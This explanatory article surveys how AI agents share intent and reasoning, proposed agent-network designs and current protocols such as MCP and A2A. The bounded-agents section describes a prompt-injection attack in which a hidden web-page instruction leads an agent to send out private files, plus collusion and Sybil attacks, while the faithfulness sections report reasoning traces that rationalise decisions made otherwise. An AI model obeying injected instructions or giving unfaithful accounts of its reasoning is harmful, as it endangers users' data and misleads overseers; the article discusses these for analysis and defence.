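# How AI agents share intent and reasoning, and whether it is safe

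## What does it mean for AI agents to share intent and reasoning?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on one task or in one environment and affect each other's results. These agents already pass each other tasks and finished answers. Some engineers now want them to share their goals, their working notes, the reasoning behind their choices, and even the numbers inside the model. *Scaling Out Superintelligence* (Pandey, 2026) proposes an ambitious version of this, an "Internet of Cognition" through which agents from different companies would pool what they have learned. Pandey writes for Outshift, a unit of Cisco that builds and promotes infrastructure for agents, so the paper is a vendor's pitch as well as a technical proposal.

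In this literature, an agent's intent means its stated goal, constraints and planned steps. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Neither term implies that the agent or model has a mind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "plan" in a similar way, to mean producing output that people would associate with planning if a human had written it.

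### How one agent's words reach another

Reid and colleagues describe the loop as three repeating steps: plan, act and observe. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions such as a web search or a booking, then gives the model the outcome as input for the next round.

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains that the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to put everything relevant into the input each time: instructions, the user's request, earlier steps and tool results. This input, called the context, is a sequence of information that current systems divide into messages labelled system, user, assistant or tool. Whether the context includes the agent's own earlier reasoning is a design choice, so even a single agent may or may not share its reasoning with its own next step.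 Some harnesses copy the reasoning from one step into the next, while others keep only the actions and their results. The paper reports that this small difference measurably affects performance.

A second agent's message arrives in the same way, as more text in the context. *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its coding agent, says that the receiving model gets the text of the message, the sender's name and usually a reply address, but never the sender's conversation history or files. The two-line sample message reports that a database change has finished, names a new column, and adds that it is safe to build on the main version of the code. The receiver does not see any reasoning the sender did before writing the message.

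A user's instructions and a peer's message both reach the model as text, so only labels and the harness's rules keep them apart. Claude Code labels the message for the receiving model as coming from another session, not the user. If acting on the message requires a permission the session lacks, Claude Code still asks the user for it. Without such rules, the model would have to work out whose words to act on.

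### A flight, a hotel and a car

In Pandey's simplest example, an airline's agent, a hotel chain's agent and a car-rental company's agent together book a beach holiday for one customer. Each agent has only the constraints of its own trade to work with. The details below are invented to show what changes as the agents share more. Suppose the rental desk closes at 22:00, and the customer has told only the hotel agent that there will be no checked luggage. The flight agent could pass on any of the following.

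| What the flight agent shares | What the other two agents receive |
|---|---|
| Result | Flight booked for $540, landing Thursday at 23:40 |
| Goals and constraints | Looking for the cheapest direct flight on Thursday, $600 at most |
| Working notes | Afternoon flight landing at 14:10 costs $635, over the limit; fares checked at 09:15 |
| Reasoning trace | The whole comparison, including the step where $635 turns out to be a $590 fare plus $45 for a checked bag that the agent assumed |
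| Latent state | The numbers the model computed internally while it produced that text |

If the flight agent shares only its results, the car agent discovers the clash after the airline has taken the money. If the flight agent states its goals and constraints before it books, the car agent can reply with its own, and they find the clash before paying for the flight. The flight agent's working notes also show that there is an afternoon flight, so no one has to search again, though that flight seems to cost too much. Only the trace shows the assumption about the bag. Once the hotel agent corrects it, the afternoon flight fits the budget.

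Agents don't always need to share as much as they can. In Reid and colleagues' own travel example, an office chatbot asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes what is usually true of travelling staff and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a form with named fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks when one is empty. This doesn't require sharing a trace. But a form catches only the gaps its designer foresaw, so one without a luggage field would not have caught the $45 bag.

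Sharing more gives the receiving agent more to process, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". A trace might also reveal information that the airline would rather keep from a hotel chain.

Agents that share reasoning today mostly share a written account of it. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes a common pattern, used in systems such as AutoGPT and ChatDev, in which one agent summarises its thought process in plain text and the next agent continues from there. Model providers normally withhold the raw reasoning trace, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, and ChatGPT shows users a summary. Agents that exchanged latent states would not use words at all. Pandey proposes protocols for exchanging latent, compressed and "semantic"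 states, and claims that people could audit the semantic kind.

### Who talks to whom

How widely agents share intent and reasoning depends on how they are connected. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. A trip-planning agent could do this for the holiday, sending one job to each of the three agents and getting three bookings back. The three would not communicate with each other, so the mistake about the bag would remain unless the orchestrator happened to see both pieces of evidence. Claude Code's "subagents" follow this pattern, returning their results to the agent that called them.

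Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams in which any teammate can message any other directly by name. Each teammate has its own context and does not inherit the lead agent's conversation history, so a new teammate starts with the project's standing instructions and the first prompt the lead writes for it.

Agents can also read and write a common store, where a note remains available after its author has moved on. The store holds shared context, which means definitions, facts and records that several agents can read and treat as common. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes running 1,000 agents this way to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and a shared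 code repository to hold the proof. The store was meant to prevent a problem from an earlier project, in which the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. Real systems mix these arrangements. One of the 1,000 agents was a lead that handed out work to the other 999, and Claude Code's teams have a lead, direct messages and a shared task list.

In Anthropic's experiments, agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggled with long-lived peers that had their own goals. Businesses seem to have drawn a similar lesson, or at least have not yet needed to test it. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few connect agents to each other by design. Customer-facing systems tend to hand a query over once, often with only one agent active at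 a time. The main exception was coding tools, which launch several workers in parallel.

Agents may also work for different principals, meaning the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. Pandey's example has three, each with something to sell. Pandey has the agents coordinate on a single shared intent, the customer's best trip, but doesn't explain why the airline's agent would recommend a rival's more convenient flight. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested a milder conflict in four simulated environments where people's agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Coordination would presumably be harder still for companies with opposed commercial interests.

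### Scaling up and scaling out

Developers can scale up by building a stronger single agent, which avoids these troubles, or scale out by running more agents that pool what they know. A horizontal architecture scales out by using many peers. One of Pandey's arguments for it is that scaling up is reaching its limits, but more recent evidence counts against that claim. Seven months later, Reid and colleagues reproduced a chart from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, which shows that the length of the software tasks agents reliably complete is still growing exponentially.

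Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives two better arguments for scaling out. Several agents can work at once, which saves time, and a group can get through more text than one model handles well in a single context. Anthropic's multi-agent research tool beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but it also used 3.75 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so much of the gain may simply come from more computation. Epoch AI adds that the large gains come on tasks whose parts need little shared context, and thinks most economically relevant tasks are of this kind. This slightly weakens the case for sharing reasoning, which is most useful when the parts depend on each other, as when a late flight lands after the rental desk has closed. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* suggests that even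 with millions of automated researchers, the progress of research may be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

Pandey's strongest point is that no single agent has, or could have, the full record of how a large organisation works, and a better model does not change that. A sceptic seems right that one strong agent could look up a fact like the rental desk's hours with an ordinary tool call, but this objection is less convincing for know-how that no database holds. In Pandey's example, a sales agent works out how to handle a complex pricing negotiation, while other agents in the same firm start from scratch on similar problems.

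Safety is a separate motive. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues, a largely academic group, propose limiting what each agent can do and spend, then combining agents in ways people can follow.

The two kinds of scaling are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The later team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and had no researcher steering it. But it ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra agents contributed.

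### What an agent will do, why it says so, and what caused it

In the holiday example, the flight agent might tell the car agent that it will book the afternoon flight because the rental desk closes at 22:00. The car agent may need only the prediction. If the flight agent does book that flight, the car agent can hold a car, whatever the reason was. The stated reason helps the car agent guess when the plan might change, for instance if the desk extends its hours. But the stated reason may not be what actually caused the choice. Perhaps the airline's instructions favour flights with empty seats, and the desk's hours made no difference.

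*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this last distinction precise. In faithful reasoning, the prompt (P) affects the answer (A) through the reasoning trace (C), along the path P → C → A. A model can also take a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the trace. In the paper's example, the prompt contains a misleading hint, and the model changes its answer to match it, but the trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. A trace can therefore be fully consistent with an answer without having helped produce it. One check is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

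Another way to check an explanation is to change the situation and see whether the decision changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such counterfactual experiments to test models' explanations of their own behaviour. It reports a case in which a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request without any sign of this in the trace. In the holiday example, we could run the flight agent again with a rental desk that never closes. If it still picked the afternoon flight, the closing time was not the deciding reason, or at least not the only one. Traces seem to have the same problem when agents talk to each other. *Echoing* (2025), a study of such conversations, found that the available traces often appeared to rationalise decisions already made in other ways. The car agent also cannot rerun the airline's agent, so it has only the message and, later, the booking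 to go on.

Testing each agent separately will not show whether such exchanges are safe. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A safety assessment also has to establish when one agent should rely on another's reasons, and how far an error such as a wrong landing time would spread before something stopped it. It has to establish whether a person reading the messages could follow what the three agents had agreed and step in soon enough to matter, and which of the three companies is responsible if the customer ends up at a locked rental desk at midnight.

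## What kinds of agent network have been proposed?

People who want AI agents to work in large groups disagree about how to organize those groups. Pandey's Internet of Cognition would give agents a common software layer for goals and knowledge. Researchers at Google place more emphasis on institutions, with roles and rules like those of a court. Others would limit each agent so that no single agent can cause much harm.

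### The Internet of Cognition

The new layer would sit on top of the standards that agents already use to find and message each other. Pandey illustrates it with an imaginary project to deploy a new kind of low-Earth-orbit satellite network for Mythos Corp, a Japanese company. The team is two agents and a person. Outshift's agent, Prometheus, is an expert in configuring networks and communicates in English. Mythos Corp's agent, Themis, handles security and compliance and communicates in Japanese. The company's chief architect makes the hard business decisions. None of the three could do the job alone, because they have little knowledge in common and because regulations, costs and usual network designs differ between the US and Japan.

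The team would first use "cognition state protocols" to agree on a shared intent, in this case to deploy a fast network safely, on time and within budget. Pandey gives these protocols five functions: grounding (tying a word or value in a message to a definition that both agents accept), discovery, resolution, coordination and negotiation. Prometheus and Themis would use them to find missing information and resolve conflicts between their records. The protocols come in three classes, which differ in what one agent sends to another.

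| Class | What one agent sends | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | The model's raw internal numbers, so that another model can continue the same line of reasoning | Local clusters of machines that run as one system |
| Compressed | A smaller, more abstract version of those numbers | Connections with little bandwidth |
| Semantic | Symbols, labels or formal logic | Agents from different vendors, and work that people need to check |

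Pandey doesn't say which class the satellite team would use. The team's agents come from two companies and a human has to follow what they agree on, so only the semantic class seems to fit.

The team would keep its shared context in a "cognition fabric", a distributed store with policies on who may use what. The fabric would hold formal models of networks, Mythos Corp's current inventory and the architect's business goals, and would track versions of each. It would also give the team access to proven network designs from Outshift's other customers. These designs might be the most useful thing in the store, but those customers may not want Mythos Corp to benefit from them. Mythos Corp could have the same worry about later customers using its satellite design. Pandey answers that companies would set detailed policies, but doesn't describe what one would look like or who would settle a dispute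 about it.

The last part is a set of "cognition engines". The satellite team would have four. Some, called amplifiers, would speed up the team's work with extra reasoning and formal modelling, and others, called guardrails, would keep it within limits on cost, security and regulation. The engines would help the team work out which principles of ground networks still apply in orbit, where it has to invent something, and when a human needs to decide. Knowing when to involve a human is probably the hardest of the three, and Pandey gives no method for it.

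The whitepaper describes what each part is for and how the parts fit together, but it mostly only names the mechanisms, with one paragraph for each class of protocol. It includes no message format, no rule for choosing between two conflicting records and no test, though Pandey cites a separate paper on layered protocols for agents. Prometheus has a real counterpart, a network configuration project that Outshift ran with the telecoms company Swisscom, but Pandey reports no results from it and calls the satellite example illustrative.

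A simpler arrangement might achieve most of the same results. Prometheus could write a draft configuration in English, Themis could list the Japanese rules it breaks, and the architect could read both and decide. The language barrier seems the easiest of the team's problems. Pandey compares today's agents to a Mandarin speaker texting a German speaker, and current language models can translate between those languages. Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents also built on each other's results with an ordinary database and code repository.

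A defender could reply that those 1,000 agents worked for one company on one theorem, while two companies with different rules and secrets need agreed definitions and a way to control who sees what. This seems right, and it is a good reason to develop the semantic protocols and the fabric, but a weaker one to develop the latent protocols, which Pandey would mainly use inside a local cluster.

### The comparison with early humans

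Pandey's first argument for the Internet of Cognition is an analogy between AI agents and early humans. On this account, individual humans became smarter between roughly 300,000 and 70,000 years ago, but their inventions tended to die with them or stay within small groups. Then grammar and recursive language let people share intentions and build on each other's inventions, a build-up of knowledge that the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the ratchet effect. Pandey thinks AI agents are still in the earlier phase, because what one agent learns does not reach the others.

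Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also draw on Tomasello in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group, not from better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy, and they consider the accounting system more intelligent than the scribe.

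The two accounts conflict in ways that weaken Pandey's. Pandey describes intelligence before language as solitary, citing a popular history and a BBC radio programme, but Evans and colleagues hold that primate intelligence already grew with the size of the social group. They also regard language models as products of the ratchet, since developers train them on the accumulated record of human communication. If so, today's agents already have language and a great deal of human culture, so they are not much like humans before language. The main thing they lack is a lasting record of their own work. That is a smaller gap, and closing it may not require a new kind of communication.

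A difference between people and software also complicates both versions. Humans had to pool their knowledge because they couldn't enlarge their brains, whereas a developer can train a larger model or let the same model work for longer. The history shows that groups can achieve things that individuals can't, but it doesn't show that using a group of agents will be better than scaling up a single agent. It also doesn't support sharing latent states, since people built up writing, law and science without access to each other's brain activity.

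Evans and colleagues do have some evidence from AI itself. An earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B read like a conversation between several perspectives that question and correct one another. When the researchers primed and amplified this back-and-forth, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models reason this way more often.

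This result could equally favour the single model, because a developer may not need separate agents if one model can carry out the whole debate by itself. Evans and colleagues would answer that a model's trace is one conversation, like the transcript of a town hall meeting, whereas effective human groups also have hierarchy, specialists and several discussions going on at once. They want developers to build these features in deliberately. Only experiments can settle whether separate agents with such features perform better than one good model.

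### Whether single models have hit a limit

Pandey's second argument is that developers are running out of ways to improve single models. According to the whitepaper's appendix, scaling up existing designs "is hitting an asymptote", a limit that a curve approaches but never passes. In support, Pandey cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", and a paper by Sara Hooker on the diminishing returns of large models. Outshift by Cisco also uses this argument in its marketing, where it presents the whitepaper to businesses as an explanation of why bigger models are not enough.

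Measures of what the best models can do have not started to flatten, which they should have done if the claim were true. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers gave models the ability to reason at length before answering, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is one data point, but the flattening that Pandey described in January should have been visible in the overall trend by then, and that trend had become steeper. The supply of computing power was also still growing, with new capacity doubling every nine months.

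Pandey also makes a narrower claim, that "brute-force" growth in data, computing power and model size is no longer sufficient. The index can't disprove this, because it measures how capable a model is, not how its developer achieved that, and reasoning was itself a change of method. But the claim gives little support to the Internet of Cognition. If better methods keep improving single models, developers who want more capability have no special reason to turn to networks of agents.

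The case for scaling out doesn't depend on single models failing. Pandey proposes it "in parallel" with research on better models, and Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats better coordination between agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are scaling models and data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. On this view, a stronger model also contributes more to a network. Pandey's point about scattered knowledge also holds however good the models get.

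It is less clear whether scaling out would lead to superintelligence, as Pandey expects. The whitepaper estimates that superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away and presents the Internet of Cognition as a way to get there sooner. Pandey leans towards defining superintelligence as AI systems that do essentially all economically valuable work better than humans and without human oversight. The satellite team, which Pandey calls "distributed artificial superintelligence", falls well short of this definition because it relies on a human architect for its hardest decisions.

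### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues focus less on how agents should exchange information than on how a society of agents could stay under control. Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its outputs and training it towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They suggest "institutional alignment" instead, in which agents fill roles that come with rules.

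One proposal is modelled on the courtroom, which works because the judge, the attorney and the jury each have a well-defined job, whoever holds it. Agents could check each other in a similar way. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups, and a court's AI might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Humans would also hold some of the roles.

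Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, extend the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They locate the intelligence of such a network in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*), the scaffold being the structure that connects the agents. They add that a well-orchestrated group can often outperform a nominally smarter single model.

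Bratton and colleagues hold that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts this for the quality of the work but not for accountability, because a named person still has to own the whole system. A company's board can't inspect a collection of agents that keeps rearranging itself, but it can ask who designed the orchestration, what the system may do, and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Neely's point seems compatible with the proposal, since a society of agents could have named owners. But somebody has to assign those owners, and it isn't obvious who would in a network that spans several companies.

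A deeper weakness of the courtroom comparison is that courts depend, at least to some extent, on who fills the roles. A judge has years of training and can lose the job for misconduct, and the two attorneys are different people with opposing interests. Suppose the labour department's AI and the company's hiring AI both run on the same underlying model. If that model tends to misread foreign qualifications, the hiring AI will reject good candidates and the auditor will probably see nothing wrong. Evans and colleagues partly address this by proposing that governments use AI systems with distinct values, such as transparency and due process. That would help if the hiring AI were cutting corners for its employer, but it wouldn't help much with a mistake that both systems make for the same reason.

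### Teams of limited specialists

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose making the agents themselves less powerful. They call an agent "bounded" when limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from fully achieving some set of goals, or discourage it from doing so. A bounded agent can still be excellent at one job, just as a calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem. The limits can be hard, such as a fixed computing budget or a ban on contacting the outside world, or soft, such as a penalty for actions with large side effects.

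Dividing an office assistant's work among a bounded team of agents might make it safer. If one agent can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone, an attacker can get it to send the files out by hiding an instruction in a web page. Security researchers call this combination of powers the "lethal trifecta", and Hyland and colleagues say that no single agent should have all three. A bounded team could divide them between agents, but this would protect the files only if the agents passed each other narrow, checkable fields, since free text could carry the attacker's instruction from the web-reading agent to the others. Hyland and colleagues therefore want fixed formats at each boundary, along with permissions, audit trails and provenance records, which show which agent produced a piece of information, when, and from what.

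Narrow agents are also easier to check. An auditor can test one against a short list of what it may receive, produce, access and spend, and when something fails, the records should help the auditor find the part at fault. Narrow agents offer less general capability for the same computing power, a trade-off Hyland and colleagues consider well worth making. They argue mainly from theory, earlier research and comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms, and call for more work to build and test such systems.

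They also answer several objections. One is that a group of simple agents can be harder to predict than a single model. They concede this, but point out that a monitor can read the messages between agents, whereas researchers struggle to interpret the numbers inside a large model. A bounded team may therefore be "less mechanistically transparent but more governable". Another objection is that the orchestrator, which has to understand the whole task, could become the all-powerful agent that the design was supposed to avoid. They propose limiting the orchestrator too, having several orchestrators check each other, and passing safety-critical decisions to humans.

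The hardest objection to meet seems to be that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. Planning, persuasion and technical knowledge all help with both ordinary work and causing harm, and a team whose members have these abilities between them can presumably do both. Hyland and colleagues reply that bounds can still separate planning from execution, and the agent that proposes an action from the one that approves it. This is sensible, but it changes the argument, because safety then comes mostly from the checks between agents and much less from the weakness of each one. Hyland and colleagues list ways these checks might fail, including collusion, manipulated reputations and Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. Sybil attacks would be a particular problem in the society that Evans and colleagues imagine, where agents can copy themselves at will.

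Developers may also be reluctant to accept the limits. General models are still improving quickly, so a company that restricts its agents gives up more each year. Hyland and colleagues hope that cheaper specialist models will make up for some of this loss. They also hope that regulation will help, because the EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on general-purpose models. They acknowledge that the cost of coordinating many agents can cancel out the savings.

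Bounded teams would be difficult to combine with the Internet of Cognition. Hyland and colleagues' answer to the problem of unpredictable groups works only if a monitor can read the agents' communication, which might be possible with Pandey's semantic protocols but not with the latent ones. The shared store is also a problem, because the fabric is valuable for giving each agent more to draw on, while a bounded agent should see only what its job requires. In the satellite project, Themis would need the Japanese regulations and Prometheus's draft configuration, but not the network designs of Outshift's other customers.

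## Which standards connect agents, and what do they leave out?

Software agents had standard languages long before they used language models. KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) dates from the early 1990s, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body, published FIPA-ACL as a standard in 2002. Both were meant to define what messages mean as well as how to send them, and neither spread widely. Today's standards get a message to the right agent in a readable form, but they mostly leave the agents to interpret it, and they don't require agents to share their reasoning.

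### The first agent languages

KQML and FIPA-ACL drew on the idea of speech acts from the philosophy of language. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as informing or promising. Every FIPA-ACL message carried a label for its act. In the holiday example, the car-rental agent might *inform* the flight agent that its desk closes at 22:00. The flight agent might *request* a later pick-up, and the rental agent might *propose* one for an extra $30. The receiver could tell from the label what sort of reply was due before it interpreted the content.

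FIPA defined these acts by what the sender believes and wants. An agent could properly inform another that the desk closes at 22:00 only if it believed this and wanted the other agent to believe it too. These definitions come closer to sharing intent than anything in the main current standards, but the rule was almost impossible to enforce because the receiver could not inspect the sender's beliefs.

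The vocabularies were a more practical problem. A FIPA-ACL message had a field for its "ontology", a formal list of terms and definitions that both agents were supposed to have. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello et al., 2025) argues that these ontologies were too cumbersome and that the field was only a label. If the airline and the rental company defined "pick-up time" differently, the standard gave them no way to reconcile the definitions. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) adds that the vocabularies took a lot of work to maintain and fitted badly with the web interfaces that companies were adopting. It says progress on communication standards stagnated between 2010 and 2020.

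Language models removed part of this problem. They can usually interpret "the desk shuts at ten" without a definition of "desk" in formal logic, so developers could connect agents with much simpler standards.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a trip-planning agent wants a rental company's agent, which it has never dealt with, to hold a car for Thursday night. The two could use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025 for passing work between agents from different vendors. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the steps.

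The trip agent starts by fetching the rental company's "agent card", a file at a fixed location on the company's web domain. The card lists the skills of the company's agent, the addresses where it accepts messages and the ways a caller can log in. Each skill can come with sample requests, which Ghumare compares to product copy because other agents use the list of skills to decide whether to send any work. The company can also sign its card cryptographically, which helps a caller confirm who published it but doesn't show whether the agent is any good.

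The trip agent then has to prove who it is. A2A uses ordinary web methods for this, such as access tokens. Its specification requires the receiving agent to reject any request without valid credentials, and not to reveal to callers that a record exists if they have no right to see it.

After logging in, the trip agent sends its message, which can combine text, files, links and structured data. The rental agent may answer a simple question directly. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier and one of a few defined states, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". If the rental agent needs the driver's age, it can move the task to "input required" and wait. To follow the task, the trip agent can check its state periodically, keep a connection open for live updates, or supply an address where the rental agent can send them.

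After the rental agent reserves the car, it attaches the confirmation to the task and marks the task completed. A completed task accepts no further messages, so if the flight is later delayed, the trip agent has to open a new task, though it can reuse an identifier that links the new task to the old conversation.

Both agents could follow all of these rules and the customer could still arrive to find the rental desk closed. If the trip agent asks for a car on Thursday without giving the landing time, the rental agent can reserve one and correctly mark the task completed. The rental agent could use the "input required" state to ask for the landing time, but nothing in the protocol instructs it to.

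### Tools and delivery

To find an available car, the rental agent probably has to search its company's booking system. It can do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides access to the booking system and lists the operations it offers, with the inputs each one requires. The agent picks an operation and fills in the inputs. In A2A the rental agent decides how to do the work, whereas in MCP it calls a function that someone has already specified.

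Until recently, an MCP client and server opened a session and kept track of it. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, drops sessions, so every request carries what the server needs to interpret it. A server that has to remember a half-finished booking can give the model a reference to pass back in its next call, which moves some state from the infrastructure into the model's context. The project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), presents this as better than hidden session data because the model can see the reference and carry it from one tool to another.

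A2A normally runs over direct web connections, so the rental company has to keep its agent reachable from outside. AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, offers SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) as another way to deliver the messages. Agents register with a network of relays that forward messages by name, so an agent behind a company firewall can still receive them. According to AGNTCY (2026), SLIM securely carries the messages that A2A defines.

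SLIM also supports groups in which every member receives every message. The flight, hotel and rental agents could share one channel, which is closer to the horizontal architecture Pandey wants than a series of separate requests. But when AGNTCY released version 1.0.0 in February 2026, A2A over SLIM still worked only between pairs of agents, and group support was planned.

AGNTCY advertises end-to-end encryption, which stops relays from reading the messages they pass on, as a core feature. However, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), the latest specification, makes encryption optional. Automatic retries and delivery receipts also depend on configuration. Two companies that adopt SLIM therefore have to check that encryption is switched on.

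### Who runs the standards, and who uses them

The Agentic AI Foundation now manages both MCP and A2A. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. A2A moved there on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). IBM's earlier competitor, the Agent Communication Protocol, had already merged into A2A in August 2025. AGNTCY has been a Linux Foundation project since July 2025, when the Linux Foundation (2025) named Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat as the project's formative members. Companies wrote the standards described here, though governments have also begun work on agent standards.

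| Standard | What it connects | Current version | Steward | Adoption, as reported by its backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent and its tools or data | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation | Close to 500 million downloads a month of its main developer kits |
| A2A | One agent and another | 1.0, fixed in March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation | More than 150 supporting organisations |
| SLIM | Agents in pairs or groups, as a delivery layer | Software 1.0.0 (February 2026); draft specification 03 (November 2026) | AGNTCY, under the Linux Foundation | Nearly 150 members for AGNTCY as a whole |

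The figure for AGNTCY comes from Cisco, which also says the project became a foundational part of the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation's own August 2026 description of its projects lists MCP, A2A and three others, but not AGNTCY. That list is no longer complete, because the foundation has since added four more tools (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*).

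SLIM is also less established as a standard than its version number suggests. Its specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's basic protocols. The draft is still an individual submission by four Cisco employees, and the task force has not endorsed it.

MCP clearly has the widest use, although downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated build systems download the same software repeatedly. The trend in downloads is more informative, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads quadrupled during the year.

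It is harder to say how much real work passes through A2A. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built it into their cloud platforms, but that doesn't show that customers use it. The most concrete deployment that the Agentic AI Foundation describes is on Huawei phones, where the company's assistant, Celia, hands jobs to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in a similar way, so that a user can ask the assistant to start a call. These agents were built separately, but their exchanges look more like one assistant operating an app than peers working out a shared plan. The foundation also says that A2A is in production in supply chains and financial services, but not how many tasks cross from one company to another. Reid and colleagues found that few businesses connect agents by design, which suggests that the number is still small.

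The foundation has grown from fewer than 40 member organisations to more than 250 since December 2025, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If companies start connecting their agents on a large scale, they will probably use these protocols, so what the protocols omit matters even though use is modest today.

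### What the standards leave to the agents

In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a survey of 18 agent protocols, including MCP, A2A and AGNTCY's Agent Connect Protocol. They judged each one on three layers modelled on human conversation. Two people need a channel (such as a phone line), a common language, and ways to check that they mean the same thing. For example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would check whether the customer means the one in Illinois or Massachusetts.

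| Layer | Question it answers | What the survey scored |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Does the message arrive? | Transport, streaming, security |
| Syntactic | Can the receiver parse it? | Message formats, stages of a task, error handling |
| Semantic | Do both sides mean the same thing? | Clarifying requests, aligning context, verifying results |

Yuan and colleagues rated each protocol's support for each of the nine items as explicit, partial, or little to none. They based the ratings mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, not on tests of running software. They call the result an interpretive summary and warn against using it as a ranking.

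The protocols did best on the communication layer, where 13 of the 18 earned the top mark for transport and most had well-defined message formats. Support for meaning was "sparse and uneven", and Yuan and colleagues describe only A2A, Agora and PXP as relatively explicit about it. MCP got the lowest mark on all three semantic items. When a protocol lacks such features, developers have to supply them in prompts or custom code. If two companies do this separately, each system can work on its own but misinterpret the other's messages.

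The broad finding seems right, but individual marks deserve some caution. MCP's score for clarification looks too low, since an MCP server could already ask the user for a missing detail or a confirmation mid-call. The database company Supabase plans to use the July version of this feature to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. However, the question goes to a person, not to another agent. The sample is also uneven. It counts IBM's protocol separately, although IBM had merged it into A2A months earlier. Another entry, CrowdES, received the lowest mark on all nine items, so it may not belong in a list of agent protocols.

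A2A's good score depends heavily on what counts as support. Yuan and colleagues give it the top mark for clarification, yet they also write that A2A doesn't specify how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both statements are defensible, because the "input required" state helps only if an agent notices the ambiguity, and an agent that confidently assumes "Springfield" means the city in Illinois won't pause to ask.

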